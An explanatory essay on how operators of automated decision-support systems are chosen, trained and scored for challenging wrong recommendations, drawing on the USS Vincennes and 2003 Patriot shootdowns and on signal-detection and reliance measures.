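# Selecting, training and assessing operators to challenge automated recommendations

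## What operators of automated systems are asked to judge

An operator of an automated system monitors the system or decides whether to act on its output. Operators include air-defence crews, officers who approve targets, airline pilots, nuclear control-room staff, baggage screeners and radiologists. Many of them use decision-support systems, which are software that recommends a classification or an action for a person to accept or reject. Employers want operators to catch the software's mistakes and to use its advice when the advice is good. Choosing and training people who can do both is difficult. Finding out whether they can is also difficult, because an operator who checks carefully and one who agrees with everything make the same decisions as long as the software is right.

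### One radar track

In air defence, a radar might detect an aircraft some forty miles away. Software then labels it friend, unknown or hostile based on its position, its speed and its reply to an identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis missile systems can both do this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes what each system leaves to its crew. In manual mode, a person assigns the label. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless a person stops it.

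In the semi-automatic case, the screen shows a hostile track and a recommendation to engage. The operator can accept or refuse the recommendation, or check it first by seeing whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, repeating the IFF query, calling the pilot by radio, or asking another unit what its radar shows. An aircraft at 380 knots covers a little over six nautical miles a minute, so it can come two miles closer during a twenty-second check, and an attacker needs only to get within range of its own weapons.

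All of these acts except plain acceptance are challenges. A challenge is an observable act of questioning an output: checking it, querying it, delaying, reporting a doubt or overriding it. An override is a decision against the recommendation.

Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which the system runs the task and the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes. A gunner under manual control sees the target, moves the gun and sees where the shot went, whereas a supervisor sees what a computer displays and instructs the computer, which directs the process. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, traced this change in air defence. Crews who once worked against one threat at a time now manage a pool of weapons against many.

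The report uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of the tasks that remain for the human: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. Judging a recommendation is a small part of that list, but it depends on the rest, because someone who has not followed the process has little to check the recommendation against. Following the process is hard: Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance research from the early 1980s in which even motivated people struggled to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it.

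Sheridan also ranked automation on a ten-step scale. At one step, the computer acts only if the operator approves. At the next, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. An operator who freezes prevents the shot under the approval rule but allows it under the veto rule, so a design choice she had no part in can determine whether her hesitation is harmless or fatal.

The other occupations differ mostly in pace and in what the operator can check a recommendation against. A pilot has other instruments, and a radiologist has the image itself and usually more than a few seconds to study it. A baggage screener may see a box drawn around a suspicious shape while the queue waits. Nuclear control-room staff can sit through long quiet periods before an alarm. An officer approving a target may have only a file that the software helped to assemble, which makes the file a poor check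 on the software.

### Four outcomes

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The system helps | The operator throws away good advice |
| **Advice is wrong** | The error goes through | The operator catches the error |

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring how well someone does this requires some statistical care, but the names for the failures come from the table.

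A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration, a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and three quarters of them did so despite contrary evidence from their other instruments. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so automation does not account for all of the errors. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the same behaviour in people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace, although researchers had long attributed such results to divided attention, because pilots do several things at once.

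An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an aircraft on autopilot drifts from the altitude in its flight plan, no warning sounds, and the pilot does nothing although the altimeter plainly shows the deviation. This error belongs in the same cell of the table as the commission error because the pilot has treated the lack of a warning as advice that all is well.

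Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. A single commission error, in which an operator follows incorrect advice, does not prove it, because a sensible operator will accept the advice of a system that is usually right and will therefore let some errors through. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the operator must also have had access to evidence against the advice. They apply this condition to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved its output in some cases after a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system and not from automation bias. That label is debatable, but it seems right that a test cannot assess an operator's judgement from her approval if she had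 no contrary evidence or no time to look at it.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that should have been accepted. The term comes from 2015 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues on people who saw an algorithm make mistakes and then avoided it, even though it outperformed human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that studies of overtrust have mostly ignored this possibility. Employers cannot ignore it, because training people to doubt everything leads them to reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

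### The USS Vincennes

In 2003 Patriot crews accepted wrong advice when they approved engagements of friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified. The usual example of a crew that went against a correct system is the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American Aegis cruiser. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with some 290 people aboard, near the Strait of Hormuz. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

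The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. The identification supervisor then picked up a military IFF code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. His instrument did not track moving targets automatically, and he had left it set to read the airfield area for almost 90 seconds, so the code could have come from an aircraft on the ground. The code soon disappeared, but the Airbus was still labelled an F-14.

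When the airliner was within about 15 miles, the sailor who relayed track information began to report that it was descending. The tapes show that it climbed continuously and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles struck. The captain's adviser on air warfare passed the reports on without checking the readout on his console, which would have shown the true altitude. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who had reported the descent. The captain had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

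The official record contradicts Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stated that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to make that judgement. They acted against correct data, but there was no correct recommendation for them to refuse. Vincennes therefore belongs in the "right advice rejected" cell only if "advice" includes what a display shows.

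Nor does anyone know for certain where the reported descent came from. Fogarty suggested that the sailor had confused range with altitude, or had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected, which the Navy's medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". Cox instead says that the captain asked about the aircraft by an old track number, which the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet that really was descending. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships, but its timeline shows that one operator briefly called up the old number when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew afterwards reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. This gives Cox's explanation some support but doesn't prove it.

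The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might have held fire had he relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive, given the other uncertainties and the little time left. The officers were reviewing the conduct of their own service or a sister service, and Cox notes that the first public version omitted the ship's entry into Iranian waters. The altitude evidence is firmer than their opinions because witnesses on a second ship, USS Sides, also recalled a climb.

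The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 from one brief electronic reading and then disregarded a continuous and accurate one, so the case was not simply one of distrust of machines. The air-warfare adviser believed his colleagues over his display. An assessment that only counted how often people went against their displays would have credited him with independence.

### Four steps of challenge

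A successful challenge has four steps: noticing that something is wrong, checking it, saying so, and acting. People on the two ships stopped at different steps.

The captain of Vincennes had little chance to notice the discrepancy himself because he was focused on the gunboats and the large screens he used could not show altitude in real time. His adviser could have checked the altitude but did not. A check can also fail, as the search of the airline schedule did.

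The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, directed a missile radar at the aircraft to provoke a reaction. He got none, found no emissions typical of an F-14 and saw that the aircraft was still climbing. According to Cox, he concluded that it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information. One of his own crew thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims, and another recalled that the two of them had reported this to a superior, but the superior did not recall hearing it.

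On Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain had also held fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile point at which he had planned to shoot. That delay also counts as a challenge, but neither the officer's warning nor the delay led to an override.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias, which affect different steps in this process. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In strong automation bias, she knows of the evidence and defers anyway. An operator who defers has already noticed the evidence and perhaps checked it, so training in reading the display will not help her much.

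This is why one test rarely covers every part of challenging a recommendation. Assessors can put a planted error, meaning a deliberately wrong recommendation or missing alert, into a simulator session and see whether an operator working alone catches it. This tests noticing and checking, but not whether she would have told a captain about the error during combat. An exercise that gives her a reason for doubt and tests whether she speaks up doesn't show whether she would have found the problem herself.

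### Trait, skill and situation

An operator may approve a planted error because of a trait, a lasting difference between people such as a general readiness to trust machines or a reluctance to contradict superiors. An employer can select for a trait if there is a way to measure it. The operator may instead lack a skill that practice can build, such as knowing which readout would confirm a claim and finding it quickly. Or she may have the right disposition and skill but still approve the error because of time pressure, noise, the rank of whoever just spoke, or a procedure that makes nobody responsible for checking. The organisation is responsible for changing these conditions.

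The Vincennes papers contain a remedy of each kind, though Fogarty, Crist and Crowe did not group them this way. Fogarty recommended a study of combat stress that would also consider a psychological profile for people in such posts. Crist wanted the Navy to measure human performance under peak load in battle simulations, which could show what crews needed to practise. Crowe wanted senior air-warfare officers to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just before firing, and asked for a way to show on the large screen whether a contact was climbing or descending. Crowe's two changes would have helped the crew that morning without any change in their dispositions or training.

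Experienced operators do not always make fewer errors with automation. In a 2023 study of mammogram reading by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, wrong computer suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Attitudes are also an inconsistent predictor. In early work, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that belief in a computer's authority strongly predicted compliance with bad advice when contrary information was in plain view. The link was weak in their 2000 study. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's team explained that attention and effort matter more than belief once people have to search for the information. A trust questionnaire may therefore help identify people who defer to the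 computer, but be much less useful for identifying those who never look for contrary information.

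## How Patriot crew certification rewarded trust in the system

Before a Patriot crew joined the operational rota, the US Army scored it on a list of tasks and certified it as ready. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot crews made eleven engagements. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting weapons to the soldiers who use them, gives these totals. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of human factors in the shootdowns and wrote or co-wrote much of what is public about it. The boards of inquiry's reports are classified, and Hawley is the source for their findings on crew training.

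Two out of eleven is 18 percent, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. With so few cases, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The rate also counts only the times a launcher fired, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the war. So a crew could watch friendly traffic for a long time without seeing a mistake that mattered, and come to trust the software on what looked like good evidence.

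### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions and so threatens the battery. Patriot units operate under Air Force control, but the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) treats the engagement as permissible. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Repeating an IFF query or asking another unit for its radar picture could have taken all of that time.

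Afterwards, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot. Units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, in which it normally fires unless a person stops it, but it could not fire while the launchers were on standby.

The arrangement failed when electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" because he wanted them prepared in case he decided to shoot. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker for the final approach and detected the F/A-18.

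Hawley's 2007 review describes the F/A-18 only as an aircraft that the system misclassified as a ballistic missile. The difference between this and the 2017 version matters for test design because crews would need to check different things. They can compare a mislabelled aircraft's actual speed and altitude with the label. If the track is false, there is no aircraft behind it, so the crew must establish whether the object exists at all, perhaps by checking whether another radar detects it. The 2017 version is probably the better guide because it is more specific and explains how the interceptor reached the F/A-18.

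The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error by letting a wrong classification stand. The tactical director's mistake is harder to categorise. He either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode, so he authorised a shot when he thought he was only preparing for one. A test that scores operators' responses to good and bad recommendations would have missed this weakness, because he never meant to accept a recommendation.

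An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. A crew can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the board held that he had enough evidence after the launch to do so. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. He calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias and does not believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. He argues that in both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the command climate reinforced it.

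This defence suits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado better than it suits the tactical director. Drills and commanders can teach a crew to trust a label, but nobody had trained the director to overlook the mode his batteries were in. However, the standby arrangement dated only from the first shootdown, so he can have had little practice with it. Hawley does not describe the evidence the board relied on, so it is hard to judge whether a competent director would have aborted the missile.

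### How the branch came to trust the system

Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air-defence school. He thought Patriot operators lacked vigilance and had an "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory for a study, which became the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where incidents like the two engagements were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again, so the team traced the causes back many years.

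Designers first automated functions and left the rest to the operators without finding out whether people could do it. A series of operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later releases and kept looking for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence. Information about the fault did not reach crew training, tactics or standing procedures. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate for the misclassifications, but Hawley found that nobody had ever tested this.

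Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, although critics later disputed how many it had hit. Stories circulated of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. Patriot's culture came to emphasise "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews still believed that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. It assigned newcomers to key posts in the battery's engagement control station and the battalion's command post. Training consisted largely of what the board of inquiry called "rote drills", and crews and commanders came to believe they were ready for combat because of evaluations that scored only those drills. The project concluded that these conditions produced the automation bias seen in 2003, and that the crews deserved only a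 small part of the blame.

Hawley had predicted part of this explanation. In 1992 he wrote the first draft of *The Human Side of Automation* to support his argument against running Patriot in automatic mode. A warrant officer from the investigating team later told him that the draft had predicted everything that happened in 2003. This supports the explanation, although Hawley also led the study that confirmed it. The study had no comparison group, such as crews who met the same misclassification and held their fire, so it cannot show how much each link in the causal chain contributed.

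### What the certificate measured

Patriot crews earned certification in graded steps that the Army calls tables. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reproduces one battalion's task list.

| Stage | Deadline after arrival in the unit | What assessors scored |
|---|---|---|
| Tables I–IV, individuals | 90 days | Setting up, maintaining and moving the equipment; knowing its symbols, switches and procedures; a low-intensity simulated air battle |
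| Tables V–VIII, crews | 180 days | Planning the defence, moving and reloading; a mid-intensity air battle |
| Tables IX–XII, crews | 270 days | Much the same tasks, with movement at night and a high-intensity air battle |

To pass a stage, a soldier needed a "Go" rating on every task for their position. Table VIII was the entry standard for a Patriot crew. According to Hawley and Mares, it was the "limited standard" the Army board meant when it called the system too lethal for crews with so little training. It had seven tasks: choosing and occupying a site, packing up the unit, setting it up again, fighting hostile aircraft, fighting ballistic missiles, reloading, and running a command post. Table XII repeated these tasks against a harder attack.

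The list has 58 entries up to and including Table VIII, only seven of which are simulated air battles. No entry involves querying a classification, recognising a false track, picking out a friendly aircraft or stopping an engagement. The closest are learning the display symbols and processing the order that sets out how the airspace should be used.

The list is limited evidence because it comes from one battalion. Its sample forms are dated 1994, and there is no evidence that crews in 2003 used the same version. It also names tasks without including the scripts of the simulated battles, so an assessor could have added a friendly aircraft. Even then, the list had no entry for scoring how the crew handled it.

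A crew could pass all this without being able to detect a wrong classification. For example, the software might correctly label all twenty tracks in a simulated battle. One crew checks each label against the track's speed, altitude and IFF reply, while another engages whatever the software recommends. Both destroy the same targets and get a Go. If the assessor also times them, the crew that never checks will do better. Hawley and Mares describe a Table VIII crew as able to cope when things are as they appear to be, which is not the case when an aircraft is misclassified.

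Certification rewarded trust in the system indirectly, because checking took time and earned a crew no credit in a branch that prized quick reactions. The list contained no instruction to mark a crew down for checking.

The scoring method also suited fixed procedures better than air battles, according to Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. Setting up a launcher is a fixed sequence of steps, so an assessor can score each step for time and errors. In an air battle, the crew's next action depends on what it has just understood, and several routes can lead to an equally good result. Hawley and colleagues conclude that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle. They wanted assessors to score whole engagements, using benchmark scenarios of known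 difficulty. They also warned that trainees recognise a scenario and start playing to it after about three uses, so a pass then mostly shows that they remember it.

Experienced people in the branch seem to have known that the certificate meant little. Some interviewees called Table VIII a "learners permit". A new officer could qualify to run an engagement after about eight months of preparation, and an enlisted operator after about nine, though maintenance took up more than half of the enlisted course. Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before an officer could do the same job, and took operators off alert duty if they failed a periodic practical examination. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either length is right, and they offer no evidence that Israeli crews catch more misclassifications. The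 Israeli rule on failed examinations may be the more useful part of the comparison, because it allows for the possibility that a qualified operator's competence will lapse.

### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force at first went to the other extreme and barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so a crew might have had to ignore a correct warning. Hawley thought the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

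In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a later, more precise software change called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It serves the same purpose as the standby arrangement without its drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Army has since stopped using automatic mode because of past shootdowns of friendly aircraft, although the system still has it. In the remaining semi-automatic mode, a person decides whether to fire, so more depends on the operator's ability to tell when a recommendation is wrong, which the old certificate did not measure.

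In 2004 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement, and training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", meaning events that nobody has warned them about. Hawley and colleagues agreed but saw a risk. If trainers merely add the anomalies of 2003 to the syllabus, crews will learn to recognise those particular faults and treat them as routine, but the next war will bring different ones. Crews need to understand that the software can be wrong in ways nobody has yet seen, and still accept its advice most of the time, because it will usually be right. Hawley and colleagues thought that crews should learn when the classifications are dependable and when they are suspect. This would require developers to be frank about their product's failures, and the team doubted that even well-prepared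 operators could always apply the distinction.

The Army had a chance to do better from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, when a unit trained for the operational test of Post-Deployment Build 6, a software release meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The test also included a new command post, because the Army had begun to accept that two people in a van should not conduct engagements alone. Hawley's team, which evaluated the soldiers' side of the test, saw the unit complete its training events without reaching its performance objectives. Too little of the training covered the air battle, the standards and methods were poor, and crews received inadequate feedback in the reviews after each exercise.

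During the test, shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley also saw test events extensively rewritten to suit what the crews could manage. He borrows the US Government Accountability Office's term "hollow test" for an exercise that takes place as required but teaches little about the system. If a badly trained crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the evaluator cannot tell whether the crew or the software was at fault. A good result is equally uninformative if the planners have removed the difficult events.

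The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports on weapons tests separately from the Army, supports part of this account. DOT&E found that Build 6 increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The test also had only one flight mission simulator for presenting targets to the system. According to DOT&E, the Army needed a second simulator to evaluate a whole battalion properly and planned to use both to present realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

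Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support releasing Build 6 on the promise that problems would be fixed later. Army rules required a plan to fix faulty equipment, but the evaluator had no authority to demand one for faulty training.

The training problem persisted after Build 6. After the Build 7 test, DOT&E reported that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". Before the Build 8 test, DOT&E added that no money was available to fix this and that management had decided to accept the risk to the test. In an assessment that covers trials as late as November 2017, DOT&E again called the training inadequate, although Patriot had successfully engaged all five real targets in the Build 8 test. The public reports do not define a complex engagement, and the details of at least the Build 7 test are classified, so these findings cannot be used to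 calculate how often crews missed misclassifications.

Hawley's judgement in 2017 was mixed. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight to firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors were also teaching crews how to query the system about a classification, which gave them practice in a kind of challenge that the old task list did not mention. But courses were not much longer, most of the new material had been added to an old syllabus, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. His team had also successfully demonstrated closely coached practice with an operational unit. The Army let units acquire the training equipment but did little to adopt the coaching. In operational tests, incidents like those in Iraq still occurred, particularly when crews met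 situations they had not trained for.

### How much was the equipment to blame?

Even so, training may have been a secondary cause. The software misclassified the Tornado, and interference produced the false track that preceded the loss of the F/A-18 and its pilot. Military IFF equipment performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many earlier exercises. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, which suggests that the trouble with identification went beyond the training of Patriot crews. Automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley's own chain of causes begins with design, and by 2017 he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise such a system reliably.

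The evidence that training mattered independently is weaker than its repetition suggests. Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* that the Army had upgraded Patriot for decades without improving operator training to match. They worked for the Pentagon office responsible for training, and their Patriot chapter includes a synopsis of Hawley's 2007 review, so it is only partly independent of that review. The DOT&E findings come from a separate office, but they concern later crews and software. The Build 6 test gave crews new software and still produced shootdowns, but it could not separate the effects of training and software because the crews lacked training and the network was also failing.

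The two shootdowns probably call for different remedies. Even a good crew might have fired at the Tornado, given less than ten seconds to decide and a label that implied an attack on their own battery. Better classification or a working IFF reply would have helped them more than another year of practice, though knowing that the software made this kind of error would have given them a reason to hesitate. The case for training is stronger with the F/A-18. A tactical director who had rehearsed the standby arrangement would have known that "ready" meant "fire", and learning that should not take 31 months. Weapon Safe has since addressed the same problem through design, which is likely to be more dependable than expecting every director to remember the mode under pressure.

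## Scoring whether an operator can tell good advice from bad

A test with planted errors can separate crews that check labels from crews that don't, which the Patriot certificate could not do. The assessor knows which recommendations were wrong and which ones the operator accepted, but still has to turn that record into a score, and some of the obvious scores rank a worse operator above a better one.

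### Three operators, one hundred recommendations

Suppose three operators work through the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are planted errors. Operator A accepts everything. Operator B accepts 85 of the right recommendations and 2 of the wrong ones. Operator C distrusts the system and accepts 50 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones.

| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
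| Agreement rate | accepted ÷ all | 100% | 87% | 51% |
| Overrides | number rejected | 0 | 13 | 49 |
| Task accuracy | (right accepted + wrong rejected) ÷ all | 90% | 93% | 59% |
| Acceptance of right advice | right accepted ÷ all right | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| Rejection of wrong advice | wrong rejected ÷ all wrong | 0% | 80% | 90% |

Operator A ranks best of the three by agreement rate, and operator C ranks best by number of overrides. Neither score accounts for whether the advice was right. C rejected good advice in 40 of 49 overrides, so counting overrides could mislead an employer worried about automation bias.

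Task accuracy does depend on whether the advice was right, yet B, who caught eight errors out of ten, scores only three points higher than A, who caught none. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates final accuracy as the system's own accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the operator overrode wrong advice, minus the share in which she overrode right advice. For B that is 90 + 8 − 5 = 93. When the software is right 90% of the time, even a perfect operator can add only ten points, so a high accuracy score mostly reflects the software.

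Schoeffer and colleagues also warn against reporting only how often people follow the advice. With an agreement rate of 87%, B could have a final accuracy anywhere from 77% to 97%, depending on which 13 recommendations she rejected. Rejecting 13 at random would give an accuracy of about 80%.

It is more useful to measure how often an operator accepts right advice and how often she rejects wrong advice, provided the assessor reports both. A scores 100% for accepting right advice without looking at anything, and someone who refused everything would score 100% for rejecting wrong advice. The accuracy formula also assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing, which holds when there are only two options. If a track can be friend, unknown or hostile, the operator may replace one wrong label with another, so the assessor should record what she did as well as what she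 refused.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The operator sees some amount of evidence against each recommendation, such as an altitude that does not fit the label or a missing IFF reply. Wrong recommendations tend to produce more of this evidence than right ones, but some right ones produce more than some wrong ones. The operator overrides a recommendation when the evidence against it passes a certain level, called her threshold.

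Signal detection theory separates that threshold from her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the standard version, in which the evidence follows one normal curve for wrong recommendations and another, equally wide, for right ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. An operator with a d′ of zero cannot tell good advice from bad.

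Call an override of wrong advice a hit and an override of right advice a false alarm. H is the number of hits divided by the number of wrong recommendations, and F is the number of false alarms divided by the number of right ones. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The threshold, c, is positive when the operator is reluctant to override and negative when she overrides readily.

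For B, H is 0.80 and F is 5/90, which gives a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of 0.4. For C, H is 0.90 and F is 40/90, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of −0.6. C caught one more error than B because her threshold for challenging recommendations was low, but she was worse at telling bad recommendations from good ones.

Operator A's score can't be calculated, because her H and F are both zero and z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually avoid this problem by adjusting the counts slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials.

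Either correction gives A a d′ of about 0.9, although she has shown no ability to discriminate. The test contained nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so adding the same half-count raises her hit rate much more than her false-alarm rate. If the assessor makes the additions proportional to the number of recommendations of each kind, the two rates are equal and A's d′ is zero. An assessor who reports a d′ for someone like A without explaining the correction could make an operator who never challenged anything look moderately able.

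Papers also differ in what they call a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following right advice as a hit. This gives the same d′ as the formula above but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in that paper means someone tends to reject advice, while in the formula above it means they tend to accept it.

The separation matters most when an employer wants to know whether a new display or course has worked. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. A language model advised them using photographs and specifications. Each person judged 16 cars, which the researchers chose so that the advice was right for 12. One group of 60 saw only the overall advice. Another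 60 also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, each with an explanation. Of the other two groups, one received the separate verdicts and the other an explanation.

The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct, which is just task accuracy. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plain advice to 66.9% with the fullest display. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Calculated from these pooled rates, d′ barely changes, from about 0.3 to 0.4, while c rises from about 0.3 to 0.6. Accuracy improved because people agreed with the model more often and it was usually right.

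The fall in rejection of wrong advice is less certain than the rise in agreement. Rejection rates did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.218). Mishra and colleagues then pooled the groups that saw separate verdicts and found that they rejected wrong advice significantly less often than the groups that did not (35.8% versus 41.9%, p = 0.040). It is safer to conclude that the richer display did not help people find errors and may have made them worse at it.

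Most of the harm appeared when the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. In those cases, showing the verdicts cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, even though their agreement did not indicate that the advice was right. Showing the verdicts made no difference when they conflicted.

A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, eight points better than the most successful group. An assessor who used accuracy as the pass mark in a test like this would therefore reward people for accepting advice without thinking. The participants were not wrong to try to judge the advice, but they were not good enough at the task for their overrides to improve their scores. Over the whole experiment, they overrode right advice about twice as often as wrong advice.

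### What the operator would have decided alone

An operator who accepts wrong advice may have known better and deferred to the machine, or she may have made the same mistake herself. A record of acceptances cannot show which happened. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The researchers exclude every case in which the advice matches the first decision, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on her own judgement.

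Two measures remain, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, write out as ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions that the person changed to match right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

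Suppose B had judged the 100 cases unaided before seeing the advice. Of the 90 cases with right advice, she gets 78 right alone and 12 wrong, and after seeing the advice she corrects 7 of the 12. Her RAIR is 7/12, or 58%. Of the 10 cases with wrong advice, she gets 9 right alone and keeps her answer in 8 of them, so her RSR is 8/9, or 89%. These counts are consistent with her earlier totals, but they show that she accepted 94% of the right advice mainly because she already agreed with it. When right advice contradicted her, she rejected it in 5 of 12 cases.

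The method is particularly informative about someone like A because it separates deferring to the machine from not knowing the task. If she had judged nine of the ten planted errors correctly on her own and then switched to the machine's wrong answer each time, her RSR would be zero and her problem would be deference. If she had got all ten wrong on her own, there would be no cases from which to calculate RSR, and she would need to learn the task before anyone could assess her reliance on the machine.

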